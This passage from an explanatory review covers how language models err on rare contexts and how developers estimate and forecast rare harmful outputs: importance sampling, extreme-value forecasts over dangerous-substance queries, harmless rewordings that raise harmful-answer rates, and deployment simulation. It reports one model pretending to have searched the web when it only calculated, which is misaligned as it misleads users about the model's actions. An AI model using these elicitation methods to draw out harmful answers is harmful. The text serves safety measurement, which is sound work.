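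The artificial processes in these experiments lack much of the structure of natural language. The formula in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) has no grammar or meaning. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their generator is probably less structured than a real language. For example, one of its sentences mentions a woman named Susan and "her husband, elizabeth bailey". In the process based on word pairs, each word depends only on the two before it.

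The results could be too pessimistic because similarities between contexts can help a model predict well after a rare one, and Zucchet and colleagues point out that their theory leaves these similarities out. The results could also be too optimistic, since natural language contains long-range dependencies that these processes lack, and a model can get those wrong.

The word counts also give zero probability to every three-word sequence missing from the stories, including many that are good English. In the experiment, any probability the model gives these is an error, but a model of real English should give them some.

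Finally, most of the test text comes from the same process as the training text. The damaged sentences are an exception, but the damage was random. The experiments therefore measure errors on rare cases that arise by chance, not on prompts chosen because the model fails on them. A deliberate search for such prompts could find much larger errors.

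## Measurements on large models trained on natural text

Researchers can't measure the local error d(c) directly on natural text, because the true distribution is unknown and almost every long context occurs once or never. They therefore measure a stand-in, such as disagreement with a larger model, disagreement between copies of the same model, or the rate of outputs that a judge considers harmful.

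### A larger model in place of the truth

Zucchet and colleagues measured the local error exactly in their process based on word pairs, and they made a similar comparison on natural text with OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They treated the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter model as the truth and computed the KL divergence from them to the predictions of the 1-billion-parameter model. The comparison covered 51.2 million positions in text from the models' training corpus, so it doesn't test either model on new text.

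They also needed a stand-in for how often a context occurs. For each context, they took the 13B model's embedding, found the 2,000 other contexts with the nearest embeddings, and computed

Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/10),

where rᵢ is the distance to neighbor i. A context with an almost identical embedding adds nearly 1 to this sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The sum, which they call the *semantic context frequency*, is roughly the number of similar contexts in the sample.

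Among contexts with about the same semantic frequency, the 1B model diverged more from the 13B model when the effective support size was larger, as in the experiment with word pairs. The correlation between the logarithms of divergence and support size reached about 0.61. It was weaker at intermediate frequencies, where most contexts already had a high divergence. A 7B model diverged less from the 13B model overall, and it improved most over the 1B model on common contexts with few plausible next tokens.

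Many rare contexts were exceptions. In one group with a semantic frequency below 10, the 1B and 13B models agreed very closely, often because the answer could be copied from earlier in the text. For example, one prefix from a biblical passage breaks off after "Abimele", and the full name "Abimelech" appears earlier in the passage. For 61% of the tokens in this group, the token and the one before it had already appeared as a pair earlier in the sequence, compared with 11.2% in the rest of the text.

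To do well both inside and outside the group, a model has to copy what followed the preceding token last time only when copying is appropriate. Outside the group, the preceding token had appeared earlier at 47% of positions, but the true next token matched an earlier continuation at only about a quarter of those. In the group, it matched at about four fifths.

### What the comparison can miss

The 13B model also makes mistakes, and the comparison can't detect an error that both models share. In the earlier two-context example, if both models reversed the true probabilities after context B, the measured error would be zero even though the true error would be 4.5 nats. If only the 13B model reversed them, the smaller model would have a measured error of 4.5 nats but a true error of zero. Shared mistakes are plausible because the two models have similar designs and training data.

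Zucchet and colleagues checked their estimate of context frequency on their word-pair process, where they knew the true counts. Over all positions in the text, the logarithms of the estimated and true frequencies had a correlation of 0.86, a figure dominated by common contexts. When each distinct context counted once, the correlation fell to 0.30, so the method ranks common contexts well but rare ones poorly. In the natural text, many of the contexts with a low estimated frequency and few plausible next tokens were also near the start of a sequence, where the model has little text to build an embedding from.

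The 13B model supplies the probabilities treated as true, the support sizes and the embeddings, so its mistakes can distort all three at once. The overall trend with support size is credible because it also appears where the true probabilities are known. The error after any particular rare context is much less certain.

### Agreement between models with different random seeds

Another approach is to compare models that differ only in their random seed, which determines, for example, their initial parameters. If training always recovered the true distribution, the seed wouldn't affect the trained model's predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between such models at 4,662 positions in held-out text. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million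 to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size.

At first, every model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Between about steps 16 and 256 of training, the models learn how common each token is, and their agreement rises sharply. Then they start to use the context, each in a different way, and agreement falls until about step 2,000. After that, agreement slowly rises again among the larger models, but the smallest models end training disagreeing about as much as they did before it.

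Agreement also depended on the token that came next in the text. By the end of training, models agreed closely where this token was frequent, but where it was infrequent they agreed less than they had before training. Agreement was higher for function words such as "the" than for nouns, and frequency still had an effect in a regression that accounted for part of speech. These results group positions by the frequency of the next token, not of the prefix, so they don't directly measure how the error depends on P(c).

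Models can agree without being accurate. Untrained models agree fairly well, but only because none of them has learned anything. The loss of the Pythia models fell throughout training, even while their predictions became less similar. To see how both can happen, suppose there are two equally common contexts, each with one correct token out of two. Two models start by giving every token a probability of 0.5, so they agree perfectly and each has an average error of 0.69 nats. Then one model learns the first context and the other learns the second, each giving the correct token there a probability of 0.99. Each model's average error falls to 0.35 nats, but the average divergence between them rises from zero to about 1.1 nats.

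Disagreement between two models proves that at least one of them is wrong. If their next-token distributions after a context have a total variation distance of t, at least one is t/2 or more from the true distribution P. By Pinsker's inequality, that model's local error is at least t²/2, which is 0.18 nats for t = 0.6. This bound holds for a single context and doesn't require knowledge of P, but it doesn't identify which model has this error. Disagreement gives no upper bound on error, because both models can predict the same wrong distribution.

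### Grammar with rare words

Grammar tests can evaluate a model on rare text even when the text's exact probabilities are unknown. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model succeeds if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated new versions of all 67 types of pair, using nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency ranges. The accuracies below are averages over seven base models.

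| | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median frequency of the chosen words | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 14 million |
| Related word pairs, such as verb and object, missing from a large reference corpus | 17.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% |

Sentence probability fell steadily as the words got rarer, with the average log-probability per word dropping by 2.58 from the most to the least frequent words. A perfect model would show a drop too, because sentences with rare words really are less probable, so the drop isn't evidence of error. LeBrun and colleagues could tell that their models underestimated rare sentences only because they knew the true probabilities. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same words removes most of the effect of word frequency, and the models lost only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points on that comparison.

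The average loss was small, but losses on some types of sentence were larger. White and Arase also asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. With very rare words, accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 15.1 points from 91.4%, and accuracy on one type of reflexive pronoun fell by 17.9 points from 90.5%. Both tests depend on the properties of particular words. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. Accuracy on number agreement, which can be judged from word endings, stayed the same or rose slightly.

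Some of the difficult pairs are also difficult for people. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the types. On the types where models had got worse, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended answer, the models' loss on these types shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear sentences explain only part of the loss.

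### What the bounds leave out

For a prefix with a probability of 10⁻¹¹¹, the bound D/P(c) is too large to rule out an error of any practical size, yet large models often predict well after such prefixes. The bound treats the error after each prefix separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prefixes. Rules the network learns from common text, such as when to copy a name or how to make a verb agree with its subject, also apply to sentences that are not in its training data.

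Rules of this kind don't help with information specific to one word or fact, such as whether "flounce" takes an object. Models have to learn such information from the few texts that contain it, as they do with the facts seen once. A rule can also fail on particular inputs, as when Gemma has trouble copying long strings of zeros, although its weakness at counting may have contributed.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the kind of context affects whether a network learns a rule or memorizes. A network can quickly memorize a context's continuation if only one is possible, so there is little pressure to find a general rule. Memorizing is slower when many continuations are possible, which gives a rule more time to develop. They haven't tested this idea, but if it is right, some of the rare contexts with many plausible continuations could be easier than their theory of storage implies.

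### Estimating failures that a test would miss

A model can perform well on most rare prompts and still fail seriously on a few. Estimating how often these failures occur requires a definition of failure, but not the true distribution P. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem with small transformers of one to four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as random English words. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction.

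They chose tokens that the model outputs between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs. If an output occurs once in a million inputs, a random sample of that size has about a 6% chance of containing at least one case.

*Importance sampling* gets around this by drawing inputs from a different distribution, under which the output is more common. It then weights each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. Suppose one input in a million produces the output, and the new distribution makes each such input 100,000 times as likely. One in ten sampled inputs then produces the output, but each of these counts as only 1/100,000, so the estimate is still one in a million. However, the method has to find inputs that produce the output, which can be as hard as finding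 an attack.

*Activation extrapolation* avoids this search. It fits a distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to values that never occurred. One version splits each vector of internal values into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs. The 65,536 inputs then give about 4.3 billion combinations, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are nearly independent. Importance sampling generally gave better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling.

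Wu and Hilton's models always output their top prediction, so the same input always produces the same output. If an output has a rate of one in a billion, the inputs that produce it have a total probability of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton were interested in such low rates because a change in the input distribution, especially a deliberate one, can make these inputs common.

Newer methods improve the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to the internal values of trained transformers. *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the next-token probabilities that a model already computes. This reduced the variance of one existing rare-event method by a median of 12%.

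### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Large models usually sample their answers, so the same query can produce a harmful answer on only some attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it on a small set of queries to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

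Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that for many distributions and large n,

−ln pₙ ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the small set. In the following example, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln pₙ by 2/3.

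| One query in | −ln pₙ | Elicitation probability pₙ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For efficiency, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a Claude model would respond with one specific harmful sentence, not the probability of harmful instructions in general. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

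The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a standard distribution to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

A smaller test, closer to the real concern, sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

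Risk can also build up when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 39%.

All of these forecasts assume that the small and large sets come from the same distribution, and they don't predict how the model will respond to a particular query. Suppose we add one query with a probability of one in a billion, and the model always gives a harmful answer to it. A sample of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, so the forecast would stay the same. The forecast would still be correct for the next 100,000 queries from that distribution, but not for someone who chooses to send the added query. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries, but they didn't test the forecasts on a changed distribution.

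### The same question in different words

An estimate for one query may not apply to a rewording of it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model. When the most likely token was always chosen, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

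Because drawing so many samples takes a lot of compute, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling over answers. They adjusted the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling, with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

Another model then wrote 25 harmless rewordings of nearly every request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the worst rewording, it was 0.19, roughly 200,000 times as high. That rewording was the most extreme of the 25, so a typical one matters less. The lowest estimates are also hard to confirm, because a brute-force check with 10,000 samples can't measure a rate of one in a million.

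Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request had versions in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but new kinds of request could be harder.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by taking prompts from users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took the beginnings of conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. After the release, they made the same measurements on real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series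 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehavior, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The simulation was more useful when behavior changed, predicting better than that assumption for eight of the 11 types of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

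The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, not to a change in the prompts. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

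They describe the forecasts as conditional on the conversations sampled. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the bias. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty of detecting rare events. Its method found severe cases of excessive resource use in ten open-weight models and two frontier models, and estimated how often they would occur. These estimates, too, are for a reference distribution of prompts.

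Better sampling can't find every failure either. A new model may have tools or abilities that the older model lacked, and conversations with the older model may contain no prompt that leads the new one to misuse them.
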